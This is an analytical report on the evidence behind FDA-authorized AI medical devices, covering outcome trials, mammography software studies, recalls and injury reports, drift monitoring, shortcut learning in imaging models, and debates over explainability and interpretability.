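Suppose that a program helps doctors catch 80% of cases instead of 75%, about the improvement in OsteoDetect's reader study, and that 5% of patients have the disease. Doctors then catch 2.5 more cases per 1,000 patients. If treatment prevents serious harm in one case out of five, the program spares one patient in 2,000. In a population where 1% of patients would otherwise suffer serious harm, the rate falls to 0.95%. The number of patients a trial needs in each group to detect this is approximately

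n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm. With the same values of z as in the earlier sample-size example (1.96 and 0.84), that is 7.84 × 0.0193 / 0.0005², or about 600,000 patients in each group. A trial with 2,000 patients in total would be hopeless. It has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the benefit is very large, such as a fall in serious harm from 10% to about 6.5%.

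Some devices could have effects that large, and researchers can measure an outcome that the device affects more directly than it affects death, such as the time until a stroke patient gets treatment. Large randomized trials of mammography software show that such research is feasible. An outcome trial is most valuable when doctors don't know whether finding more disease helps patients, or when a device tells them what treatment to give.

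Coleman (2026), in a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, accepts that many devices lack robust clinical evaluations but warns against mandating a remedy that doesn't work. Requiring an outcome trial for every device would probably be such a remedy. Testing a device at several hospitals and with the clinicians who will use it costs far less, but the summaries rarely describe such tests. The finding that only 56 of 717 radiology devices had a test with a human in the loop is therefore a more serious criticism of the system than the finding that only three of 1,357 devices had an outcome trial.

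The FDA has started a pilot program on patient outcomes for digital health devices, and four companies were taking part by September 2026, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026).

### Missing studies, missing publication and missing explanations

Abulibdeh's team told the radiology news site AuntMinnie that the lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep" (*Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*). The agency sees data that it doesn't publish, and some information must be missing only from the public record. For example, Wu and colleagues found no sample size in 59 of 130 summaries, but any company that ran a study knew how many patients were in it.

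Outcome trials are different because a company whose device had saved lives in a trial would have every reason to advertise the result. Successful trials are therefore unlikely to exist only in the FDA's files, though failed ones might.

| Complaint | What is missing | Would a full explanation of the model resolve it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company states that it did no clinical study | Evidence, unless the device didn't need a study | No |
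| No trial measured patients' health | Mostly evidence | No |
| No test included clinicians | Evidence in some cases, publication in others | No |
| No results by hospital or patient group | Evidence in some cases, publication in others | Partly |
| The summary omits sample sizes or performance goals | Publication | No |
| The predicate was itself cleared on likeness | Neither; the weakness is in the legal standard | Partly |

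An explanation of how a model works would help most with results by hospital, because it could expose a shortcut, but only a test would show how often the model fails at other hospitals. An explanation could also help a reviewer decide whether a new model works the same way as its predicate, but both models could still be inaccurate.

The other complaints are about what happens outside the model. Even an engineer who could trace every computation in ContaCT wouldn't know whether radiologists had started reading scans more slowly when no alert arrived, or whether patients recovered better in hospitals that bought the software.

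## How authorized devices have performed in use

Mammography software is one of the few kinds of AI-enabled device that researchers have evaluated after clinics began using it. Early versions, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. The FDA first approved CAD in 1998, and by 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, was paying for it. Radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms in 2008, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

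### Early mammography software

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) was the first large study of CAD in ordinary clinics. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities started using CAD during those years, so the researchers could compare performance before and after.

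Digital mammograms replaced film. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, from 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009.

| | Without CAD | With CAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fenton and colleagues, seven facilities: sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
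| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Lehman and colleagues: sensitivity | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At the seven facilities, specificity fell by more than chance could explain, while the rise in sensitivity could easily have been chance. Biopsies went up by about a fifth, but the facilities found almost exactly as many cancers as before. A follow-up study in 2011 again found lower specificity and no gain in sensitivity.

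None of these studies was randomized, so clinics that bought CAD may have differed from other clinics in ways that affected accuracy. Lehman and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the same radiologists' readings with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was lower with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). The interval nearly reaches 1, so the evidence that CAD did harm is much weaker than the evidence that it didn't help.

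### Why good test results did not carry over

Radiologists using CAD found more cancers in laboratory tests. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) had 19 radiologists read the mammograms of 120 women, 31 of whom had a cancer found between screenings. The radiologists caught the cancer in 32.2% of readings without the software and 42.1% with it. With the software, they also called back 23.9% of the healthy women for further tests, up from 16.9%.

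In that test, the software led to about two extra callbacks for each extra cancer found. But a quarter of the women had cancer, compared with around five in 1,000 at an ordinary screening clinic. If the software changed radiologists' decisions by the same amounts at such a clinic, screening 2,000 women would find one extra cancer and lead to about 140 extra callbacks. The calculation is rough, because the cancers in the test were unusually hard to see.

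Later reader studies had the same limitation. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* reports that breast radiologists' sensitivity rose from 81.1% to 84.3% with CAD on a set of 100 images, 30 of which showed a malignant lesion.

The software in the 2003 test also put an average of 2.8 marks on each woman's films. A radiologist screening 1,000 women would have to consider 2,800 marks to find about five cancers. A radiologist who dismisses hundreds of false marks for every true one may well start to dismiss the true ones too. Radiologists could also look less carefully where the software has marked nothing, which would have been dangerous in that test because CAD marked only 16 of the 31 cancers. Lehman's results fit either explanation.

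Researchers still disagreed about CAD after Fenton's study. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008), Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues predicted that CAD would become increasingly important if designers paid more attention to some neglected problems.

### A randomized trial of newer software

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a newer program, Transpara, in a different role. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI support. According to Lund University, the program gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious findings.

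In early results, AI-supported mammography reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers, according to *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026). The final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), covers interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that the screening missed.

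| | Two radiologists | AI support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The trial showed that AI support was not worse than two radiologists by more than a margin set in advance, which is a good result for a method that nearly halved the work. It did not establish a reduction in later diagnoses, although news outlets, including ecancer, reported one of 12%. The rates in HealthDay (2026) correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and a 95% confidence interval based on those counts runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more.

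The figures also imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. But only 11 fewer cancers appeared with AI in the next two years. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found later, and some might never have harmed the woman. Longer follow-up could help show how many were of each kind.

The MASAI trial is much stronger evidence than most AI-enabled devices have, but it doesn't establish how Transpara would perform in an American clinic. The trial compared screening that used Transpara with standard reading by two radiologists. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the trial is weak evidence of how much Transpara would help there.

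### What recalls show

For most other devices, the public evidence from actual use consists of recalls and injury reports. In a recall, a company may take the product off the market or correct it in place, for example with a software update.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had 182 recall events between them. There were fewer separate problems, because one fault can lead to several recall numbers and affect several devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events, and delayed or lost functions for 44.

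Companies began 79 of the recalls (43.4%) within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues call about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. They were comparing how early the recalls came, but Reuters later reported the result as double the recall rate. Lin and colleagues found that companies had recalled 5.8% of AI-enabled devices, a lower share than for 510(k) devices without AI. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers from Lee's team.

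The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the device included hardware, so the result may be weaker support for requiring more studies before authorization than it seems.

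*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues and found recalls for 43 of them, at a median of 458 days after authorization.

| Group of devices | Number | Recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company reported a clinical study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Company stated that it did none | 218 | 7.8% |
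| Summary didn't mention the subject | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Without adjustment, recalls were about three times as common among devices with no study as among those with one. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other features, the hazard of recall for devices with missing information was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, and the interval (0.84 to 3.52) was consistent with no difference. They still report an increased likelihood in their abstract because they counted any association that was at least 80% likely to be in that direction. Weak evidence is plausibly linked to recalls, but the link is probably smaller than Lee's figure.

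Recalls also depend on someone noticing a fault. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices in Lee's study and had 91.8% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast. Another possibility is that big companies sell more units and have more people looking for faults. A program that misses a quarter of the cases it should catch may never be recalled if nobody counts the misses.

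### Why injury reports miss wrong answers

Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain problems to the FDA, which collects the reports in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The system dates from a time when devices were mostly physical objects such as stents and artificial hips.

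Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, looked for reports from 2010 to 2023 on AI-enabled devices. They found 943 reports for a set of 823 devices, and two products accounted for 594 of them: a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. (The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, which can't be right, since the four most-reported product types in its own table account for only 82%.)

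A product can have many reports without being dangerous, because its maker may be unusually diligent about reporting or the product may have many users. The database doesn't record how often anyone uses a device. Several reports about the glucose monitor describe mistakes by users, such as testing with expired strips. The only two reports classified as deaths concern that monitor, and neither family blamed the device.

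The reports also leave out basic facts. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices generally. The location is among the most useful things to know for an AI model, because its accuracy can vary from one hospital to another.

The main problem is that a wrong answer from a model is often not a malfunction, and better forms would not fix that. The FDA authorized IDx-DR knowing that it would miss some patients, so when it misses one in a clinic, it is working as expected.

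Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, nobody can call the estimate wrong, because it left a 20% chance of that. But if the program estimates 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly unreliable. Someone would have to look at all 100 cases together to see this, but the reporting system collects cases one at a time.

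A doctor who finds a program useless will probably ignore it, which isn't a reportable event either. The FDA may therefore never learn that a device it authorized doesn't help patients, and CAD could have failed to help them for decades without a single report.

### The TruDi reports

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's sinuses. Its maker added machine learning in 2021, about three years after the system went on sale. A Reuters investigation from February 2026, reprinted by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found that the FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries before the change and at least 100 after it.

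According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients had strokes after a major artery was damaged, and both are suing. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent, the company that sold the system, accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

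The rise from fewer than three reports a year to about 25 is large enough to justify an investigation, but it could have several causes. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would not have changed. Publicity and lawsuits can prompt more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. According to the lawsuits, the same surgeon performed both operations that led to strokes, so his technique is another possible explanation. To find out whether the AI was at fault, investigators would need to know how many operations used each version, and how far the position on the screen was from the real one.

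Integra's reply has a weakness too. A database that can't prove a device caused an injury can't clear the device either.

Reuters found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 of the reports said that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 and found one rhythm that the device had missed, and attributed some of the others to how the data were displayed. Outsiders can't check this, because the company declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case.

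### Mistakes in using a device

Problems with how people used a device were the most common kind among the 43 recalled products in Ren's study, affecting 12 of them. Products with such problems had about three times the hazard of recall, although the estimate is very uncertain (0.97 to 10.71).

Some of these mistakes come from how a program presents its answer. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that reports a patient's diabetes risk as log odds, a statistical scale that most people can't convert to a probability in their heads. Doctors could misjudge many patients even though every number was correct. In 2019, a heart analysis by the company HeartFlow wrongly came back negative, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow traced the error to a human analyst, not its software.

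Hospitals often rely on a clinician to catch a device's errors. In a talk covered by Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, questioned how much this protects patients. A hospital can require a doctor to look at every X-ray that a program has read and still not know how often the doctor notices the program's serious mistakes.

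Suppose a program misses 10% of fractures. If doctors catch four out of five of those misses, 2% of fractures go undetected. If they only glance at the images and catch one miss in ten, 9% go undetected. The hospital's written policy is the same in both cases, and the only way to distinguish them is to audit the doctors' readings.

### Drift

A locked model can lose accuracy as patients, scanners or medical practice change, and this loss is called drift. Babic and colleagues distinguish two forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change. With the imaginary lung device, this might happen because the hospital buys a new X-ray machine that produces darker images, or starts to see older patients. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes, for example because a new virus leaves shadows on the lungs that look like the disease.

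The device's positive predictive value also shifts if the disease becomes rarer or more common, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Drift is hard to notice from inside a hospital. Suppose the new X-ray machine lowers the lung device's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Among 1,000 patients, the device now misses ten sick people instead of five, and the number it flags falls from 140 to 135. That number can vary by 20 or so by chance alone, so a drop of five would not stand out. Harvey (2026) warns in *Sharp focus* that this kind of decline can go unnoticed for months.

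By the earlier sample-size formula, the hospital would need about 85 sick patients to detect the drop reliably, and therefore about 1,700 patients in all. It would also have to find out which of them were really sick. Patients the device flags usually get further tests, but those it clears, who include any sick patients it missed, often don't. The mammography studies could get around this because cancer registries record who develops the disease, but few other conditions have records as good.

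### Efforts to monitor devices

In September 2025, the FDA asked hospitals, companies and others how they measure the accuracy of AI-enabled devices in use, where they get their data, what prompts a closer look, and how people's use of a device changes over time. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that many of these devices are evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The request doesn't propose any policy. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025.

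No binding requirement has followed so far. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA (2026) also asked about monitoring. The agency has lost some of the people best able to do this work. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The health department says it is still recruiting.

The most concrete step is an FDA contract with ECRI to track how AI-enabled devices perform in hospitals. ECRI (2026) announced it on December 3, 2026. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes a plan to analyze 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so results are a long way off. In August, ECRI (2026) separately extended its own problem-reporting network to cover AI errors.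 That network may collect more detail than MAUDE, but someone still has to notice an error and choose to report it.

Schabacker also said in his talk that "There can't be any black boxes". The disclosure he requested from suppliers, though, was something like a nutrition label showing who was represented in the data behind a device. A hospital could use such a label to judge whether a device's test results apply to its patients, but it would still have to measure the device's accuracy itself.

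Monitoring can show things that no study before authorization could, such as whether ContaCT still finds blocked arteries on scanners that didn't exist when Viz.ai tested it, or whether radiologists have come to depend on its alerts. Regulators are now considering whether to accept less evidence before authorization in return for more monitoring afterwards. That would require regular measurements of accuracy, with confirmed diagnoses and a count of the patients involved, and the FDA's public databases of recalls and adverse events contain neither the diagnoses nor the count.

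## Whether understanding the models would have prevented failures

A hospital that counts a device's mistakes learns about a fault only after it has affected patients. Someone who understood the model might foresee the fault, if its cause lies inside the model. Outsiders can rarely check this for authorized devices, because manufacturers seldom publish their models. Nearly all the evidence comes from models that researchers themselves trained on archives of medical images. Most of these models were never authorized as devices, so they show how this kind of model can fail but don't establish that authorized products have failed in the same way.

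### Pneumonia models that recognized the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

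A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an area under the ROC curve of 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but 0.815 (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) on patients in Indiana.

Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861. The network scored only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone. Splitting the results by hospital would therefore have revealed the problem, even without the Indiana data. In Indiana, the network did at least as well as networks trained at just one of the two hospitals, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, though Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences could be chance. The failure was that 0.931 was a poor forecast of how the network would do elsewhere.

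To confirm the cause, the researchers built training sets in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but the rate at each hospital varied. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the network scored 0.899 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

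Inspection played a smaller part. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Maps of the regions it relied on highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right. But in a typical NIH image, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with 95% confidence, so covering the tokens would have done little to hide the hospital. The maps also cover only the network that identified hospitals, and the pneumonia network may have used different cues.

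Training and testing at a single hospital isn't a safe alternative. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency ones every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The emergency department used another manufacturer's machines and stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

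### COVID-19 models and the edge of the X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported models that could detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. The X-rays of infected patients usually came from one source and those of other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. One of their datasets combined 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 NIH images, and the other came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain.

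Models trained on either dataset did well on new images from the same dataset and poorly on images from the other. Those trained on the first dataset lost half their predictive performance on images from the second.

The drop revealed a problem but not its cause, so the researchers used saliency maps, a type of heatmap. The maps highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. To check whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. When the researchers instead swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, at most four swaps had as large an effect.

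Outside testing revealed a problem, inspection suggested a cause, and an experiment confirmed it. Anyone who can run a model can do this kind of experiment, but the maps helped the researchers decide which part of the image to edit.

Some shortcuts worked in both datasets. For example, infected patients' shoulders tended to sit higher in the picture, and moving the shoulders up in one uninfected patient's image raised the model's predicted odds of infection about 700-fold. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease, and that testing at other hospitals may not be enough. The warning about testing is sound, but the claim about performance is less certain. They showed that positioning and the patient's sex could act as shortcuts in both datasets, but did not measure how much of the remaining accuracy depended on them.

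Developers can find some shortcuts by examining the data before they train their own model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one suspicious property of an image. If such a network can separate sick patients from healthy ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper reports shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method can rule out only the properties that someone thought to check. Collecting more images doesn't necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, although collecting less biased images can.

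### Race, and failures hidden in an average

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists had generally thought almost impossible. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images.

The researchers then tried to find out how the networks did this. Body-mass index alone scored 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build scored 0.65, so these didn't explain the result. Heatmaps showed no consistent region, and the networks could usually predict nearly as well from a single square of a three-by-three grid as from the whole image. They even worked on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays.

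In the study by Gichoya and colleagues, a behavioral test easily revealed that models could identify patients' race, but inspection failed to explain how. The study doesn't show that diagnostic models use race, or establish any new differences in accuracy between racial groups. The researchers' concern rests partly on earlier work, in which chest X-ray models were more likely to wrongly classify Black and female patients as healthy. Comparing error rates between groups reveals such differences, and the researchers recommend that developers do this routinely.

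The finding may not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasounds but predicted race less accurately, and that the race predictions carried over poorly to another institution. The race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

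Some groups are harder to find than racial ones because nobody has recorded who belongs to them. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Suppose 80 of 100 test patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, and a model catches 76 of them but only 10 of the other 20. Its overall sensitivity is 86%. In an emergency department, where patients haven't been treated yet, its sensitivity is 50%. Testing at ten more hospitals with the same mix of patients would give about 86% at each.

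### The case against requiring explanations

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still not certain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to adopt treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London wants regulators to restrict each AI system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate and reliable.

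The analogy with drugs is a good reason to judge devices by their results, but it sets a high standard for those results. A modern drug trial often measures what happens to patients, so it captures the effects of a drug's mechanism even if no one understands it. Most AI-enabled devices have only accuracy figures from stored cases. Devices also need to be tested differently from drugs, because a model's inputs change with the scanner and the technician, while a drug is the same chemical in every hospital.

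Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object to the available methods for explaining a model's outputs in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*. A heatmap can show that a patch of lung influenced the output, but not what the model detected there. A doctor who sees a shadow in that patch will naturally assume that the model responded to it too. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation instead, including at other hospitals, and advise against requiring explainability.

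Many explanations of a machine-learning model's outputs come from a second, simpler model that imitates it. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that these explanations only approximate the original model and can give users a false sense of understanding. An approximation that is right for most patients may be wrong for the unusual patient whose diagnosis the doctor wants to check. Babic and colleagues would prefer regulators to focus on evidence of safety and effectiveness, such as clinical trials, rather than on explanations.

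Tests of heatmaps support much of this criticism. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven ways of producing them. Radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality on X-rays, and other radiologists marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. All seven methods located the abnormalities significantly less well than the benchmark radiologists. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but it fell furthest behind the radiologists on small abnormalities with complicated shapes. The comparison can't show whether a misplaced heatmap misrepresents the model or the model is really using something outside the abnormality.

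Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) avoided this ambiguity in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. They planted artifacts in training images, so they knew which models relied on them. The explanation methods they tested did a poor job of revealing an artifact to someone who didn't know what to look for, especially when the artifact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some methods also suggested that a model relied on an artifact when it didn't.

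### The case for looking inside

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) agrees that explanations of opaque models are unreliable. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models*, she argues that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, the original model would be unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in places. In one of her examples, a heatmap showing the evidence that a photograph is of a husky looks much like the heatmap showing the evidence that it is of a flute.

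Rudin proposes building models that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules. She and Babic's team start from the same weakness but reach opposite conclusions, largely because they disagree about how much less accurate readable models are. Rudin thinks they are often just as accurate, which is plausible for a program that uses a few dozen facts from a patient's record. It is harder to believe for images, which most devices on the FDA's list analyze, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Researchers have built image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but a person still has to judge what each part and its example have in common.

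A simpler model can also take shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues tried a smaller network, and then a basic statistical model that used features from a network trained on photographs. Neither generalized better to new hospitals. These models weren't readable in Rudin's sense, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on simplicity to prevent shortcuts than against relying on readability.

The argument for inspection is stronger when a shortcut is present in every available test set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test images often contain the same misleading patterns as the training images. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) explains why more testing may not help. Suppose one model detects disease and another detects how the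 patient is positioned. If disease and positioning go together in every patient who can be tested, both models give the same answers, and no accuracy test can tell them apart.

A single sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show whether the model relies on positioning. If no such patient turns up, a tester has to create one by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. The tester would have to suspect positioning before trying either, and inspecting the model could raise that suspicion.

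But inspecting a model can't establish whether the suspicion is justified. Oh and Jin point out that an accurate explanation shows a model's use of positioning in the same way as its use of lung shadows. Someone who knows medicine has to judge which use is legitimate.

Completely shared shortcuts are probably rare. Many people with collapsed lungs have no drain, but a test set may include few of them or not record which ones they are. A company can fix the test set without understanding its model, as long as someone thinks of drains. Zech and colleagues mention that someone had already pointed out by 2018 how often drains appear in the NIH's images of collapsed lungs.

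### What interpretability research has found in medical models

Since 2025, several groups have tried to improve on heatmaps with mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Researchers look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what it detects.

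Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used this method on the chest-drain problem in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). They added a simple classifier for collapsed lung to a network already trained on X-rays. They trained the classifier on 1,152 images in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did, and tested it on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of disease and drain. Its accuracy in the worst of these four groups was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

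The autoencoder produced 12,288 features. A language model rated how likely each of the 120 features that best separated sick patients from healthy ones was to reflect something other than disease. Without seeing any drain labels, it picked out features for drains, electrocardiogram leads, printed text and image borders. The researchers then retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on such features. In several versions, the retrained classifier was at least as accurate in its worst group as the classifier trained on balanced data.

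This is good evidence that inspection can identify a shortcut that perfectly predicts the training labels, but the setting was artificial because the researchers had created the shortcut themselves. They also chose the method's settings using patients whose drain status they knew, so they still needed some of the labels that inspection was supposed to replace. An accuracy of 56% is only slightly better than a coin toss, and with 25 patients in a group, its confidence interval runs from about 37% to 73%. The researchers did not test the repaired classifier at another hospital.

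Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for shortcuts in a network with 144 attention heads, components that determine which parts of an image influence one another. One head concentrated on the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays and 158 of 200 NIH images. When the researchers painted over the corner, the head's attention tended to shift toward the lungs.

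They then disabled the same head in a version of the network trained to diagnose chest disease. This changed ten of the 200 diagnoses. The share that changed was about the same for images in which the head had concentrated on the corner (4.9%) as for the others (5.2%). When they also disabled two other suspicious heads, the shares rose to 9.8% for the corner images and 11.7% for the others.

The results fit two explanations equally well. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the shortcut is spread over many components of the network, where ordinary testing can't detect it. A simpler explanation is that the diagnoses don't depend on the text. The original network had learned from everyday photographs, and the head may respond to any small, high-contrast pattern in a corner. The researchers could have painted over the text and checked whether the diagnoses changed, but they report only the change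 in attention. A regulator who rejected models with such a head might reject good ones.

A study of prostate cancer comes closest to showing that understanding a model can help it work under new conditions. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used 8,141 tissue samples, each imaged in two ways. They found the features that best distinguished the two sets of images, switched those features off, and trained a model to predict relapse within five years. This improved predictions on images prepared differently from the training images. The best number of features to switch off depended on which images the model would be used on. All the images came from one in-house collection, and the researchers needed both sets to find the features. A company with images from a second scanner could also simply test its model on them.

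Other studies describe what models detect without testing whether they fail elsewhere. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) found that ten of a mammography model's 16,384 features were sometimes enough to nearly match its original accuracy. For suspicious calcium deposits, seven of the top ten features were active in the regions that experts had marked, while some others responded to the background. Judging from the images, Nakka describes the features for masses as a weaker match, but the paper's overlap scores for the retrained model are higher for masses (about 0.17 on average) than for calcium deposits (about 0.11). *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists the difficulty of validating interpretations among the field's basic problems.

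None of these teams inspected a model, predicted that it would fail at a particular hospital and then confirmed the prediction there. A regulator would need that kind of evidence before accepting inspection in place of a test.

### Which failures insight would have caught

The table sorts failures of authorized devices and research models by what would probably have revealed them. Some of the entries are judgment calls.

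| Failure | Better choice of test cases | Monitoring in use | Insight into the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early mammography software that didn't help radiologists find more cancers in clinics | Partly | Yes | No |
| IDx-DR's sensitivity, ten points lower in its trial than in the laboratory | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
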